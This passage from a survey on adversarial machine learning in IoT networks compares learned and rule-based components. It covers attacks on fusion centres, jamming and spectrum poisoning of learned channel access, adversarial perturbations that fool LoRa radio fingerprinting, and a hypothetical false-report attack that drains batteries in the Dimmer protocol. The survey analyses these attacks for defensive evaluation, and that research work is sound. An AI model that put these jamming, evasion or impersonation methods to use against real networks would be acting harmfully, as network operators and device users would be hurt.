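The constraints stop some attacks but not others. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested models that recognise people's movements from changes in Wi-Fi signals, and found that attacks succeeded far less often when they had to obey the physics of radio. But Pierazzi and colleagues produced Android malware that evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, taking only minutes per app on average. A feature-space result is therefore a poor estimate of the real risk, and the size of the error depends on the application. Vitorino and colleagues warn that a model may also seem more robust than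 it is because its testers used examples that would never occur in real traffic.

Problem-space attacks also make it easier to compare learned detectors with rules. A signature list has no weighted features to shift, but it can be tested on the same altered packets as a learned detector.

### An attack through some of the devices

In many IoT systems, an attacker who captures devices can completely control some of a model's inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) simulates 20 devices that report measurements to a fusion centre, a server that combines them into one yes-or-no decision. The fusion centre uses a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples of both classes. The attacker controls some of the devices and sees every decision, but doesn't know how the fusion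 centre makes it.

For the first 2,000 rounds, the attacker records the captured devices' measurements and the fusion centre's decisions. The attacker then trains a five-layer neural network to predict the decision from those measurements alone. In each later round, the network gives a prediction and a confidence between 0.5 and 1, which the attacker uses to decide whether to attack. In an attack round, the captured devices send measurements altered just enough to cross the network's decision boundary. In all other rounds, they send their true measurements, which helps them avoid detection. The attack works best when the honest devices' measurements are inconclusive, because a few false reports can then change the decision.

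An attacker who had captured 8 of the 20 devices reversed 83% of the targeted decisions at a confidence threshold of 0.7, and 72% at a threshold of 0.75. The success rate approached 100% as the number of captured devices grew. Eight devices are 40% of the network, though Luo and colleagues call them a small portion, and capturing that many could be difficult if they are spread over several sites.

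The attack reversed 83% of decisions in the rounds where the attacker struck. If the attacker struck in one round in ten, the attack reversed about 8% of all decisions. Luo and colleagues describe the threshold for striking inconsistently. In one passage the attacker strikes when the network is unsure, and in another when its confidence exceeds the threshold, so it is unclear which rounds the 83% covers.

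Luo and colleagues did not test a rule-based fusion centre, but we can calculate how often a majority vote would fail against 8 devices that always vote wrongly. The vote fails if at least 3 of the 12 honest devices also err, making 11 wrong votes out of 20. If each honest device errs independently 10% of the time, this happens in 11% of rounds, and if each errs 20% of the time, in 44%. Without the attacker, the vote would fail in fewer than one round in a thousand in either case. The rule is therefore also vulnerable, and an attacker who struck only in uncertain rounds would succeed more often per attempt. The simulation shows that the learned fusion centre is open to attack, but it does not measure the security gap between the learned centre and a rule-based one.

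### Three measures of the gap

Once the threat model is fixed, a study still has to choose what to measure. Let J be a score for how well a controller does its job, such as the percentage of packets it delivers, and let e be the conditions it faces, including any attack. The simplest measure is performance under attack, J(controller; e). Another is the drop from clean performance, which is the score without an attack minus the score with one. The third is regret:

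$$R(e) = J(\text{best policy};\, e) - J(\text{controller};\, e)$$

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) uses regret to separate avoidable failures from harsh conditions. If a jammer blocks every channel, all controllers score badly and regret is low. If the jammer blocks one channel and the controller stays on it, regret is high.

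Different measures can disagree about which controller is more robust. Suppose an attack lowers a learned controller's score from 94 to 80 and a rule's score from 75 to 70, while the best alternative scores 85 under the same attack. The learned controller loses more points than the rule (14 versus 5), but its score under attack is closer to that of the best alternative (5 points below versus 15).

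| Measure | Learned | Rule | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance under attack | 80 | 70 | Learned, by 10 |
| Drop from clean performance | 14 | 5 | Rule, by 9 |
| Regret | 5 | 15 | Learned, by 10 |

Reporting only the drop would make the rule look more secure, even though it does worse than the learned controller both with and without the attack. A component that never worked would show no drop. The drop does measure how much damage an attacker can do to a service that already depends on the controller. If the warehouse needs a score of at least 85, the rule is inadequate even without the attack, while the learned controller becomes inadequate only under attack.

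Measuring regret separates the learned controller's 14-point drop into two parts. No available alternative could have avoided the first nine points of loss, from 94 to 85. The other five are the controller's own shortfall, which a better policy could recover.

When both controllers face the same conditions, the difference in regret equals the difference in performance, because the best alternative's score cancels out. The two differences can diverge when each controller faces an attack designed for it. Suppose the attack on the rule makes conditions so harsh that even the best alternative scores only 72. The rule still scores 70, so its regret is 2, against 5 for the learned controller. The learned controller now performs 10 points better than the rule, even though its regret is 3 points higher. An operator choosing between them should go by performance, since harsh conditions do the same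 damage whether or not anyone could have avoided them. Regret is more useful to a designer who wants to know whether the controller can improve.

Nobody knows the best possible policy for most networks, so Hè and colleagues run several established hand-written controllers under the same conditions and measure regret against the highest score. The best possible policy would do at least as well, so true regret is at least as large as measured regret. A learned controller that beats all of these hand-written controllers has a measured regret of zero or less, even if a much better policy exists.

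### Conditions for a fair comparison

Studies of learned components are hard to compare with one another, and comparing a learned component with a rule is harder still because the two may not use the same data.

The learned and rule-based components should do the same task at the same operating point. A detector that catches 95% of attacks may look better than a signature list that catches 80% only because its threshold is lower. The two should therefore have the same false alarm rate before anyone compares their missed detections. The metric should also match the attacker's goal, because a test of throughput will miss an attack that only drains batteries.

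The learned component and the rule should have the same inputs where possible. If a learned detector receives 115 features and a rule receives one packet count, a difference in their results may come from the extra information rather than from learning. The rule should also be tuned as carefully as the learned component, because its default settings may not suit the test network.

The attacker should have the same resources, such as power, time or captured devices, against both the learned system and the rule-based protocol. A 5% limit on changes to each feature is meaningless for a rule that does not use those features. Random interference at the same power is a useful control. If it does as much harm as the attack, the study has measured reliability and provides little evidence about security.

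The attacker should also adapt to each design. Jamming timed to CoAP's five transmissions will miss a controller that retransmits at other times, and input shifts calculated from a model's weights will have no special effect on a packet-rate threshold. Testing both components with an attack designed for one therefore favours the other. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias when comparing learned and hand-written congestion controllers, which set how fast a sender transmits. It trains an adversary against each controller, limits the adversary's interference, and in one set of tests disturbs only a measurement that all the controllers use.

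Vitorino and colleagues similarly test intrusion detectors by generating a separate set of altered traffic for each model from that model's own predictions, with up to 30 attempts to disguise the attack traffic. A model that withstands all 30 attempts might still fail against more attempts or a better search. Researchers should therefore search for attacks on a rule as thoroughly as they do for attacks on a learned model, or the component they examined less will appear more secure.

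## Attacks on learned channel access and radio identification

A device on a shared radio channel has to decide when to transmit, and the network has to identify which device sent each packet. Rule-based protocols use an energy threshold to tell whether the channel is busy and a secret key to verify a device's identity. Researchers have attacked learned components that do the same jobs, usually without testing the rules under the same attacks.

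### A transmitter that predicts idle slots

Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) simulated an early attack on learned channel access in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*. Their network has four radios on one channel: an IoT transmitter, its receiver, a background transmitter with its own traffic, and an attacker. Each time slot has three phases. In the sensing phase, the IoT transmitter measures the power on the channel. In the data phase, it sends a packet if it expects the channel to be idle. In the feedback phase, the receiver sends a short acknowledgement if the packet arrived.

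The transmitter makes its decision with a neural network that has three hidden layers of 100 units. The network takes the ten most recent power readings and outputs "idle" or "busy". Past readings help because the background transmitter, once active, keeps sending until its queue is empty, so busy slots tend to come in runs.

Sagduyu and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples and tested it on 500 slots. Their percentages correspond to 112 idle slots and 388 busy ones. Without an attack, the network misclassified 3 idle slots as busy and 4 busy slots as idle, and the transmitter delivered 108 packets. Its normalised throughput (packets delivered divided by idle slots) was 96.43%, and its success ratio (the share of attempted transmissions that arrived) was 95.58%.

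The attacker begins with an exploratory attack. It cannot query the transmitter's neural network or see its readings, so it takes its own power readings and listens for acknowledgements. It can recognize these without decoding them because they are short and follow data packets. The time between two acknowledgements is always a whole number of slots, so the attacker can infer the slot length. After 1,000 observations, it trains a second neural network to predict whether the transmitter will succeed in a given slot.

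This second network differs from the first because the attacker measures the channel from a different place and predicts acknowledgements instead of idle slots. In a companion study, *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019), the attacker's network still missed only 4 of 95 successful transmissions and wrongly predicted success in only 8 of the other 405 slots.

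### Jamming data, jamming sensing and imitating a priority user

The attacker can now save its energy for slots where the transmitter would have succeeded. The simplest attack is to jam the data phase so that the receiver cannot decode the packet. The attacker can instead transmit during the sensing phase, which makes an idle channel seem busy and keeps the transmitter silent. Sagduyu and colleagues call this spectrum poisoning, but it is an evasion attack when it misleads a model already in use. It becomes a poisoning attack only when the false readings enter the model's training data.

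Both attacks can also target retraining. The transmitter labels a slot idle if an acknowledgement arrives and busy if its packet fails, so jamming the data phase produces false labels. Jamming the sensing phase produces false readings. In the retraining tests, the transmitter updated its network with 1,000 more examples collected under attack, and the attacks then stopped.

| Attack | Idle slots judged busy | Busy slots judged idle | Normalised throughput | Success ratio |
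|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68% | 1.03% | 96.43% | 95.58% |
| Data jamming | 22.69% | 70.25% | 22.70% | 23.12% |
| Data jamming during retraining | 53.10% | 31.96% | 46.40% | 85.00% |
| Sensing attack | 91.96% | 1.29% | 8.04% | 64.29% |
| Sensing attack during retraining | 65.18% | 29.64% | 46.43% | 33.77% |

Under the sensing attack, the transmitter delivered 9 packets instead of 108. It is unclear what the two error rates in the data-jamming rows measure, because that attack comes after the transmitter has made its decision. The 85% success ratio after retraining also conflicts with the rest of its row. A transmitter that misses 31.96% of busy slots would send about 124 packets into them, which would lower the ratio to roughly 30%.

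The third attack exploits a priority system in which the transmitter must give way to the background user. Whenever the transmitter detects the background user, it waits two slots before trying again. The attacker replays the background user's signal during the sensing phase.

| Attack | Idle slots judged busy | Busy slots judged idle | Normalised throughput | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
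| None | 19.62% | 0.83% | 79.62% | 98.10% |
| Priority imitation | 88.08% | 0.42% | 11.92% | 96.88% |
| Priority imitation during retraining | 26.54% | 14.17% | 74.23% | 85.78% |

The sensing attack also uses less energy than data jamming. Sagduyu and colleagues assume a data phase nine times as long as the sensing phase, so at the same power, attacking the sensing phase takes one ninth of the energy, a saving of 88.89%. This figure depends entirely on the assumed ratio, and a ratio of four to one would save 75%. Priority imitation needs 46.20% fewer transmissions than the sensing attack because one false signal silences the transmitter for several slots. At the nine-to-one ratio, it would use about 6% of the energy of data jamming.

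In the companion study's equal-energy comparison, jamming the data phase with enough energy for one slot out of nine cut throughput from 98.96% to 41.67%. The same energy used on the sensing phase cut throughput to 3.13%, or three packets in 96 idle slots. However, the attacker's network uses a power reading from the current slot, so the attacker has to measure the channel, compute a prediction and start transmitting before the sensing phase ends. Computing the prediction alone took about 0.31 milliseconds on a small graphics processor.

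### What an energy threshold would also lose

Neither study tests a rule-based transmitter, so neither measures the difference in security between learned and rule-based transmitters. The obvious rule for the same job is to transmit whenever the measured power is below a threshold. The positions and powers in the first simulation can be used to estimate how well this rule would perform.

Average noise power is 1, every radio transmits at a power of 1,000, and a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. The background transmitter is about 18 units from the IoT transmitter and adds 3.1 to the IoT transmitter's reading. The attacker is 20 units away and adds 2.5. The average reading is therefore 1 in an idle slot, 4.1 in a busy slot and 3.5 in an idle slot under attack.

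A threshold of 2.5, about halfway between idle and busy, would classify the attacked slot as busy. A threshold of 3.8 would resist the attack on average, but the readings fluctuate, so the transmitter would often send into busy slots. The attacker could also move closer or use more power. The threshold rule would probably lose most of the slots that the neural network lost.

Data jamming would affect the learned transmitter and the threshold rule equally once they transmit. The receiver can decode a packet only if its signal is at least three times as strong as noise and interference combined. The transmitter's signal and the attacker's both arrive with a power of 10, and the noise has a power of 1, so the ratio is 10/11 and the packet fails regardless of how the transmitter chose the slot. Against the threshold rule, the attacker wouldn't need a neural network, because it could predict a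 transmission just from seeing that the channel is idle.

Priority imitation relies on the two-slot wait, which engineers wrote, so a threshold rule with the same wait would also stop transmitting. The attack closely resembles primary user emulation, an older attack in which a radio pretends to be a licensed user of the channel.

Damage from retraining can outlast the attack. A transmitter with a fixed threshold recovers as soon as the attacker stops, but the retrained network's throughput stayed at about 46% with no attacker present. The size of this lasting damage is uncertain, since the same kind of attack left throughput at 87.27% in the companion study. An attack could also have lasting effects on a rule that recalibrates its threshold from recent noise measurements, although a designer could limit how far the threshold moves.

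Rule-based networks are also vulnerable to jamming. One example is LoRaWAN, the standard protocol for networks that use LoRa, a low-power radio technology for sending small amounts of data over long distances. *Security Issues of Low Power Wide Area Networks* (Basu, Gu and Mohapatra, 2020) explains that a LoRa packet can take as long as three seconds to send, which gives a jammer time to read the header, decide whether to block the packet and then destroy the rest. Because the devices transmit at random times, the network cannot easily distinguish this attack from ordinary collisions.

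### Defences that mislead the attacker

Sagduyu and colleagues defend the transmitter by corrupting the attacker's training data. The transmitter deliberately makes some wrong decisions, such as staying silent in an idle slot, so that the attacker learns from misleading acknowledgements. It reverses decisions only in slots where its network is confident, because those reversals are most likely to mislead the attacker. About half of the slots qualify, and the transmitter reverses its decision in a fraction p of them.

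The transmitter does not know how the attacker will train, so it tries different values of p and keeps the one with the highest throughput. Against priority imitation, the best value was 22%, which raised throughput from 11.92% to 32.31%, still far below the 79.62% without an attack. Part of this gain may be luck, because the transmitter chose the best of 11 noisy results, and values of 21% and 23% gave only 26.15% and 25.77%. Sagduyu and colleagues tested the defence only against priority imitation in this study.

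The companion study reports a larger recovery from the sensing attack, from 3.13% to 76.04%, when the transmitter reverses 60% of its decisions. But the transmitter then sends about 404 packets in 500 slots, most of them into a busy channel, and only 73 (18.07%) are delivered. A simple rule that ignored its readings and transmitted in every slot would do better on both measures, delivering about 95 packets with a success ratio of 19%, at least until the attacker switched to jamming data. The defence's extra packets also drain the battery and disturb other users. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest that the receiver could send misleading acknowledgements instead, with a one-bit flag from the transmitter to coordinate them.

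Another approach is to detect the false readings. *Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics* (2024) describes a check at a fusion centre that compares inputs' distances from the classifier's decision boundary with those seen in training. Readings altered just enough to cross the boundary may lie unusually close to it. Under typical settings, the method detected up to 99% of attacks with fewer than 1% false alarms. An attacker who knows about the check could try to match the usual distances, but would have to alter the readings more.

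### Jammers trained by reinforcement learning

A jammer can also use reinforcement learning to improve its attack while the victim adapts. *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) simulates 16 channels, two of them good in each slot. The good pair moves through the channels in a nearly regular cycle. A controller trained over 500,000 slots learned this cycle and chose a good channel about 95% of the time, or more than 85% when it tried a random channel in one slot out of ten.

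The jammer blocks one channel per slot and earns the highest reward when it blocks a good channel that the controller has chosen. It first listens without jamming, then attacks. When the controller starts to adapt, the jammer stops, which encourages the controller to return to its old policy. The jammer then retrains for 200 slots and attacks again.

This attack reduced the controller's accuracy to an average of 14%. The crudest rule, picking channels at random, would find a good one 12.5% of the time with no jammer, so the attack removed almost all the benefit of learning. The controller's regret was high because the jammer blocks only one channel and at least one good channel always remains. A jammer limited to 30% of slots still reduced accuracy to 34.6%.

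Wang and colleagues tested three defences:

| Defence | How the controller uses it | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled randomness | Varies how often it picks lower-ranked channels, depending on its recent accuracy | 39% |
| Imitation attacker | Trains a copy of the jammer and picks another channel when the copy predicts an attack | About 90% |
| Two dissimilar policies | Switches between them when its accuracy falls | About 52% |

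The imitation attacker works best, and it chose the same channel as the real jammer 82% of the time, but it assumes that the jammer also uses reinforcement learning. The two-policy defence does not need this assumption, and it can help distinguish an attack from an ordinary change, which is the only one of the two that calls for retraining. Accuracy under this defence stayed around 55% during jamming but fell almost to zero when the order of the good channels changed without a jammer.

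Retraining under attack can increase the damage. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, simulated two transmitters that choose among four channels and five power levels. A jammer that blocked two channels at a time cut their combined data rate from 8.4 to less than 1.5 bits per second per hertz. The jammer needed 20,000 slots of training, while the transmitters needed 500,000. A jammer that chose channels at random cut the rate to below 5, so much of the damage did not depend on predicting the transmitters' choices.

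When the transmitters retrained against the learned jammer, they eventually stopped transmitting. With two channels jammed, the combined reward was often high when one transmitter stayed silent, so each learned to stay silent too often. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues saved 72 versions of the controller during retraining, selected eight that behaved differently from one another, and rotated them. This restored the rate to more than 5. A fixed rule cannot learn to stop transmitting, although a jammer might predict it even more easily.

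More recent studies give the transmitter more choices. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025), the jammer attacks when it senses a transmission above a threshold, and it varies its channel and threshold. The transmitter uses Q-learning to choose its channel, power and modulation (how it encodes bits in the signal). It kept its data rate high as the jammer's behaviour changed.

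Abdolkhani and Hamouda (2025), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks*, simulated a battery-powered device that can recharge from radio signals. One learned component decides whether to transmit or recharge, another picks one of five channels, and a third sets the transmission power. Against a learned jammer, this design came closer to ideal performance than three other learned designs. But its inputs include an indicator of the jammer's activity in the current slot, which a real device might not be able to measure before it transmits. They did not test a rule-based protocol.

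### A comparison with fixed frequency hopping

*Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Hu, 2025) compared learned channel selection with another rule, frequency hopping, on ten simulated channels. Under frequency hopping, a transmitter changes channels in a predetermined, random-looking order, so a jammer cannot stop it by blocking one channel. The simulated jammer followed a fixed pattern, such as sweeping steadily across the band.

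Hopping achieved about 65% throughput under this jamming, while a standard reinforcement learning controller reached 97%. Zhang and colleagues' controller, which also predicts the power on each channel, came close to 100%. The security gap here favours learning by more than 30 percentage points, because the jammer's pattern is easy to learn and the hopping rule does not adapt to it.

The test does not show how much of this advantage comes from learning, because the learned controllers receive 200 milliseconds of measurements across the entire band while the hopping rule receives none. A fairer comparison would use a written rule that avoids recently jammed channels based on the same measurements. One layer of the learned controller alone has about 41 million weights, far too many for a sensor. Zhang and colleagues assume that the controller runs at the receiver. It sends its channel choices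 over a separate control link, which the simulated jammer listens to but does not block.

Zhang and colleagues then added a second jammer, trained by reinforcement learning, that attacks three neighbouring channels at once. Their controller again outperformed hopping, but its throughput fell from about 95% when the second jammer kept a fixed policy to 70% when the jammer updated its policy as often as the controller did. Hopping gave the learned jammer little to exploit, but that protection depends on keeping the order of channels secret, since a jammer that knew the order could block every hop.

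### Recognising a LoRa device from its signal

A network can try to identify a device from small flaws in its radio, a method called radio frequency fingerprinting. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, manufacturing leaves differences in parts such as oscillators and amplifiers. These differences distort the signal without preventing communication. Older systems measured one or two chosen flaws, such as error in the transmission frequency. Newer ones train a neural network on the signal itself, and this model can detect combinations of flaws that engineers might overlook.

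Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, used outdoor recordings of two LoRa devices, made with a receiver five metres away. They divided the recordings into 32-microsecond pieces of 32 samples. Each sample is two numbers that together describe the signal's strength and phase at one instant. A convolutional network identified the correct device from one piece 93.30% of the time, and a much smaller network, with 6,522 parameters, did so 91.80% of the time.

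They also tested whether an attacker could imitate a device. The attacker records the device's signal and estimates how often each sample value occurs using kernel density estimation, which centres a narrow bell-shaped curve on every recorded value and averages the curves. The attacker then draws new values from the resulting distribution to produce a rogue signal. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different), the rogue signals scored 0.0096.

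Even so, a second convolutional network distinguished legitimate signals from rogue ones with 97.55% accuracy, accepting 98.0% of legitimate signals and 2.9% of rogue ones. The network may have relied on small differences in power and phase that Sagduyu and Erpek gave the rogue signals. A more careful attacker might reduce these differences, but a real rogue transmitter would add its own hardware flaws.

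### Small changes to the signal

An attacker can do better by calculating a perturbation that exploits the classifier. Sagduyu and Erpek used the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used to make small, coordinated shifts to images of digits, though the perturbation to the radio signal had half the signal's power. Random noise did not cause a major drop in accuracy, so the damage came from the direction of the shifts and not just the added power.

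The table shows the convolutional device classifier's error rate when the perturbation targeted that classifier, the separate network that detects rogue signals, or both.

| Target of the perturbation | Errors under attack | Errors after adversarial training | Accuracy without attack after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device classifier | 98.70% | 0.29% | 96.02% |
| Rogue-signal detector | 56.15% | 2.75% | 96.34% |
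| Both | 69.40% | 6.79% | 90.19% |

A perturbation made for the rogue-signal detector transferred poorly to the device classifier, where the 56.15% error rate was close to the 50% that random guessing would produce with two devices. The combined perturbation worked better against the device classifier, with the practical advantage that one transmission can attack both networks. Sagduyu and Erpek also trained a single network to do both tasks. At higher perturbation power, more than 90% of attacks succeeded on each task when the aim was to make rogue Device 2 look like legitimate Device 1.

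After adversarial training, the device classifier had a suspiciously low error rate on attacked signals (0.29%, compared with about 4% on unaltered ones). The attack uses the correct label to calculate its shifts, so the network may have learned to infer the label from the shifts. If so, its resistance might not extend to perturbations calculated differently. Sagduyu and Erpek warn that the defence may not work against types of attack absent from its training.

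*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* reports experiments with ten LoRa devices. The fast gradient sign method caused identification errors on 87.2% of packets. Projected gradient descent, which repeats the calculation in several small steps, raised this to 96.2%. When the attacker tried to make packets appear to come from one chosen device, up to 98.9% did.

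Both methods require knowledge of the classifier and a new perturbation for each packet. A universal perturbation avoids both requirements. The attacker takes many recorded signals, adjusts a single perturbation until adding it changes how a substitute classifier labels most of them, and then uses it on every packet. This attack caused errors on 81.7% of packets even though the attacker knew almost nothing about the target system.

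The attacks in these experiments add the perturbation digitally, directly to the classifier's input, so they represent a worst case. An attacker who wants to disrupt someone else's packet would face the timing and channel problems of attacks over the air. An attacker who wants to pass as another device has an easier task, because they can build the perturbation into their own signal, though it would still have to survive the channel and the receiver's processing.

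### What a key proves and a fingerprint adds

LoRaWAN uses secret keys to identify devices. In the version that Basu and colleagues describe, each device has a unique 128-bit root key that the network also holds. To join, the device sends a request that contains its identifiers, a number it should use only once, and a 4-byte integrity code calculated from these values and the key. The server repeats the calculation and accepts the request if the codes match. The device and the network then derive two session keys, one to calculate the integrity codes of later messages and one to encrypt their data. Each message also has a counter so that the server can reject old copies.

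A matching code shows that someone with the key created the message and that nobody has altered it since. An outsider who guesses the code of a join request has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. The code does not show which radio sent the message or whether the temperature reading in it is correct.

This guarantee depends on engineers implementing the protocol properly. In LoRaWAN 1.0, devices choose the number in the join request at random, and one common chip generates it from fluctuations in received signal strength. Basu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a strong jammer made the chip repeat its numbers. Repeated numbers can cause the server to reject a legitimate device or help an attacker reuse an old request. Version 1.1 replaces the random number with a counter that the device keeps in permanent memory. This fix is easy to specify, but older devices may need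 new hardware to adopt it.

An attacker who extracts the root key from a captured warehouse sensor can join the network as that sensor, forge its readings and decrypt its data. A stolen session key does less damage. Until the device obtains new keys, the integrity key lets the attacker sign messages and the encryption key lets them read data. Since every device has different keys, the theft does not expose the other sensors.

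A fingerprint can help in this case because the attacker's radio has different flaws from the sensor's. The server would receive a valid code from an unfamiliar transmitter and could raise an alert. The sensor doesn't have to compute or transmit anything extra for this check. The check is most useful against an attacker who has stolen the key but not the sensor, since a thief who transmits from the captured sensor also has the right fingerprint.

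But a fingerprint gives no guarantee comparable to a key's. Its error rate is measured on particular devices, at a particular distance, against particular attacks. If 2.9% of rogue signals pass and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 24 attempts. A receiver could reduce this risk by checking many pieces of each packet, but a perturbation that fools the classifier might work on all of them. Adding a sensor is also harder, because the network has to learn its signal, whereas a key system only needs another key.

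LoRaWAN's rule is therefore far stronger than the classifier against an attacker without the key, but it accepts every correctly formed message sent from another radio with a stolen key. In that case, the classifier in Sagduyu and Erpek's test would have caught 97.1% of the simple imitations.

The server also has to combine the two checks carefully. If it accepted a message that passed either check, an attacker would only have to fool the classifier. If it required both checks, the classifier would reject 2% of legitimate signals, a high rate for a sensor that reports every few minutes. The server could instead require a valid code for every message and investigate a device only after several fingerprint mismatches.

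## Learned retransmission and routing in low-power networks

A packet can still get lost after a device gains access to the channel, so the network must decide how often to repeat packets and which devices should relay them. Low-power networks base both decisions partly on what devices report about themselves. An attacker who captures one device can therefore influence the others, whether the controller is rule-based or learned.

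### A neural network on a 4 MHz device

Dimmer (Poirot and Landsiedel, 2020) is a protocol that uses a small neural network to set the number of retransmissions. It spreads packets by flooding. Each device that receives a packet repeats it at the same moment as its neighbours, usually several times, so the packet reaches the whole network without a route. More repetitions help a packet survive interference but use more energy.

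Devices communicate in rounds, which were four seconds apart on the first test network. A coordinator opens each round by announcing the schedule and the number of repetitions, N, which can be from 0 to 8. Each device then has a slot of at most 20 milliseconds to send its packet. The packet includes two bytes of feedback on the device's reliability (the share of expected packets it received) and the average time its radio was on. At the end of the round, the coordinator runs the neural network, which lowers N by one, raises it by one or leaves it unchanged.

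The neural network has 31 inputs. Ten are the lowest reliabilities that devices reported, and ten are the radio times of the same devices. Nine encode the current value of N, and two record whether the wireless network lost any packets in recent rounds. The inputs feed 30 hidden units and then three outputs, one for each action. This requires 1,020 weights and 33 constants, which take up 2.1 kB at two bytes each. On test devices with a 4 MHz processor and 10 kB of RAM, each decision took 90 milliseconds and needed 400 bytes of RAM for intermediate results.

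During training, the controller received this reward for each round:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.3\,N/8 & \text{if no packets were lost} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward for a round without losses is 0.89 with three repetitions and 0.70 with eight. If eight repetitions always prevented losses, their average reward would be higher whenever three repetitions led to losses in more than 21% of rounds.

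Poirot and Landsiedel trained the neural network on a larger computer, using recordings from 18 devices, and then froze its weights. An attacker can mislead the finished network with false inputs but cannot retrain it.

### Comparison with hand-written controllers

The main rule-based baseline was a PI (proportional-integral) controller, which adjusts N using the current shortfall in reliability and the sum of past shortfalls. Poirot and Landsiedel tuned it by experiment on the test network, so it was a stronger baseline than a rule with default settings.

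In the first comparison, two jammers occupied the channel 30% of the time for five minutes and later 5% for another five. Both controllers delivered 99.3% of packets over the whole experiment, but Dimmer kept the radio on for 12.3 milliseconds per slot and the PI controller for 14.4. Dimmer used about 15% less radio time because it could distinguish light interference from heavy, while the PI controller jumped to the maximum number of repetitions after any losses and came down slowly. In separate tests with steady interference, Dimmer's advantage disappeared when jamming took up more than about 15% of the time, because both controllers then needed every repetition.

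The second comparison used 48 devices, with a layout and WiFi interference that were not part of Dimmer's training. LWB, which Dimmer is based on, always used three repetitions. Crystal, a hand-built protocol, changes channels, acknowledges packets and adds transmission opportunities when it detects noise.

| Protocol | Packets delivered, weaker WiFi interference | Packets delivered, stronger WiFi interference |
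|---|---|---|
| LWB (fixed repetitions) | 93.6% | 27% |
| Dimmer (learned) | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Crystal (hand-built) | 100% | 99% |

The gap of almost 69 percentage points between Dimmer and LWB is not all due to learning, because Dimmer also had two features written by engineers that LWB lacked in this test. It changed channels and resent unacknowledged packets, while LWB stayed on one channel. The PI controller performed about as well as Dimmer under the WiFi interference, although its settings fluctuated heavily in normal conditions. Dimmer raised N to 8 as soon as it detected the interference, so a rule that always used eight repetitions might have delivered a similar share of packets, but with more repetitions than needed in quiet periods.

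Crystal did best, but its designers had tuned it after trials on this test network, while Dimmer had not been trained or tuned on it. Dimmer's result is impressive for a system trained on 18 devices and mostly on a different kind of interference. But the test site's operators chose the interference settings, and the interference did not adapt to any of the protocols, so the comparison measures reliability. An attacker who knew how Dimmer makes decisions might disrupt it more than the WiFi transmitters did.

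### What false feedback could do

One way to exploit those decisions is to send the coordinator false information. This analysis is based on Dimmer's published design, not on a reported attack.

Suppose the network is free of interference and 17 of the 18 devices report 100% reliability. The attacker has captured the remaining device and makes it report 0%. Since the neural network uses the ten lowest reports, the false one will be among them. The attacker also controls the radio time that goes with it. If the coordinator uses the reports to decide whether a round had losses, the attacker can also change the two history inputs, for a total of four of the 31 inputs.

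The attacker gains nothing by reporting 0% instead of 50%, because Dimmer treats all values below 50% the same. The captured device can also stay silent instead of sending a false report, because the coordinator counts a missing report as 0% reliability and maximum radio time. An outsider without keys could produce the same effect by jamming one device's slot, which takes at most 20 milliseconds out of every four seconds. Counting a missing report as a failure is sensible under ordinary interference, because reports from the devices with the worst reception are the most likely to go missing.

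A single bad report may not be enough to make the neural network raise N. Its training rewarded it for preventing any loss, which should make it raise N readily, but it may have learned to do so only when several devices report trouble. Poirot and Landsiedel published their code, so anyone could test this by giving the neural network one bad report and nine good ones. An attacker who had captured ten devices could supply all ten reports. Ten devices are more than half of an 18-device network but only about a fifth of a 48-device one.

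If the attack worked, N, the number of repetitions, would rise from 3 to 8 in five rounds, or 20 seconds. Radio time could reach the full 20 milliseconds per slot, roughly double the 9.55 milliseconds that Dimmer used in quiet conditions with its energy-saving features on. The batteries would drain much faster, while packet delivery would barely change. Once the attacker stopped, Dimmer could return to three repetitions in about 20 seconds, since its weights are fixed and it keeps data only from recent rounds.

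The attacker would have much more difficulty lowering N. A false report of 100% hides only the captured device's own losses, and the neural network still receives the low reports from uncompromised devices. Using the ten lowest reports therefore protects delivery but increases energy use.

A PI controller that used the same reports would have a similar weakness. If it responded to the lowest report, one captured device could drive N to the maximum. If it used the average of 18 reports, a single false report of 0% would lower the average by 5.6 percentage points, and the accumulated shortfall would grow for as long as the false reports continued. The PI controller would probably also take longer to recover, as it did after real interference. False reports cannot affect LWB's fixed setting because it ignores feedback, but LWB lost 73% of packets under strong WiFi interference. Both the learned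 controller and the PI rule are vulnerable because they adapt to reports.

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) studies a comparable attack on learned traffic lights. A single roadside attacker, who knows little about the traffic and cannot access the model, sends false vehicle reports to influence which direction gets a green light.

An engineer could make either retransmission controller ignore a device whose reports stay bad when N is at its maximum. Dimmer can already exclude chosen devices from its assessment of interference. But Poirot and Landsiedel warn that excluding devices may leave part of the network unprotected, because a device whose reports stay bad may be next to a source of interference.

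### Learning against adversarial rewards

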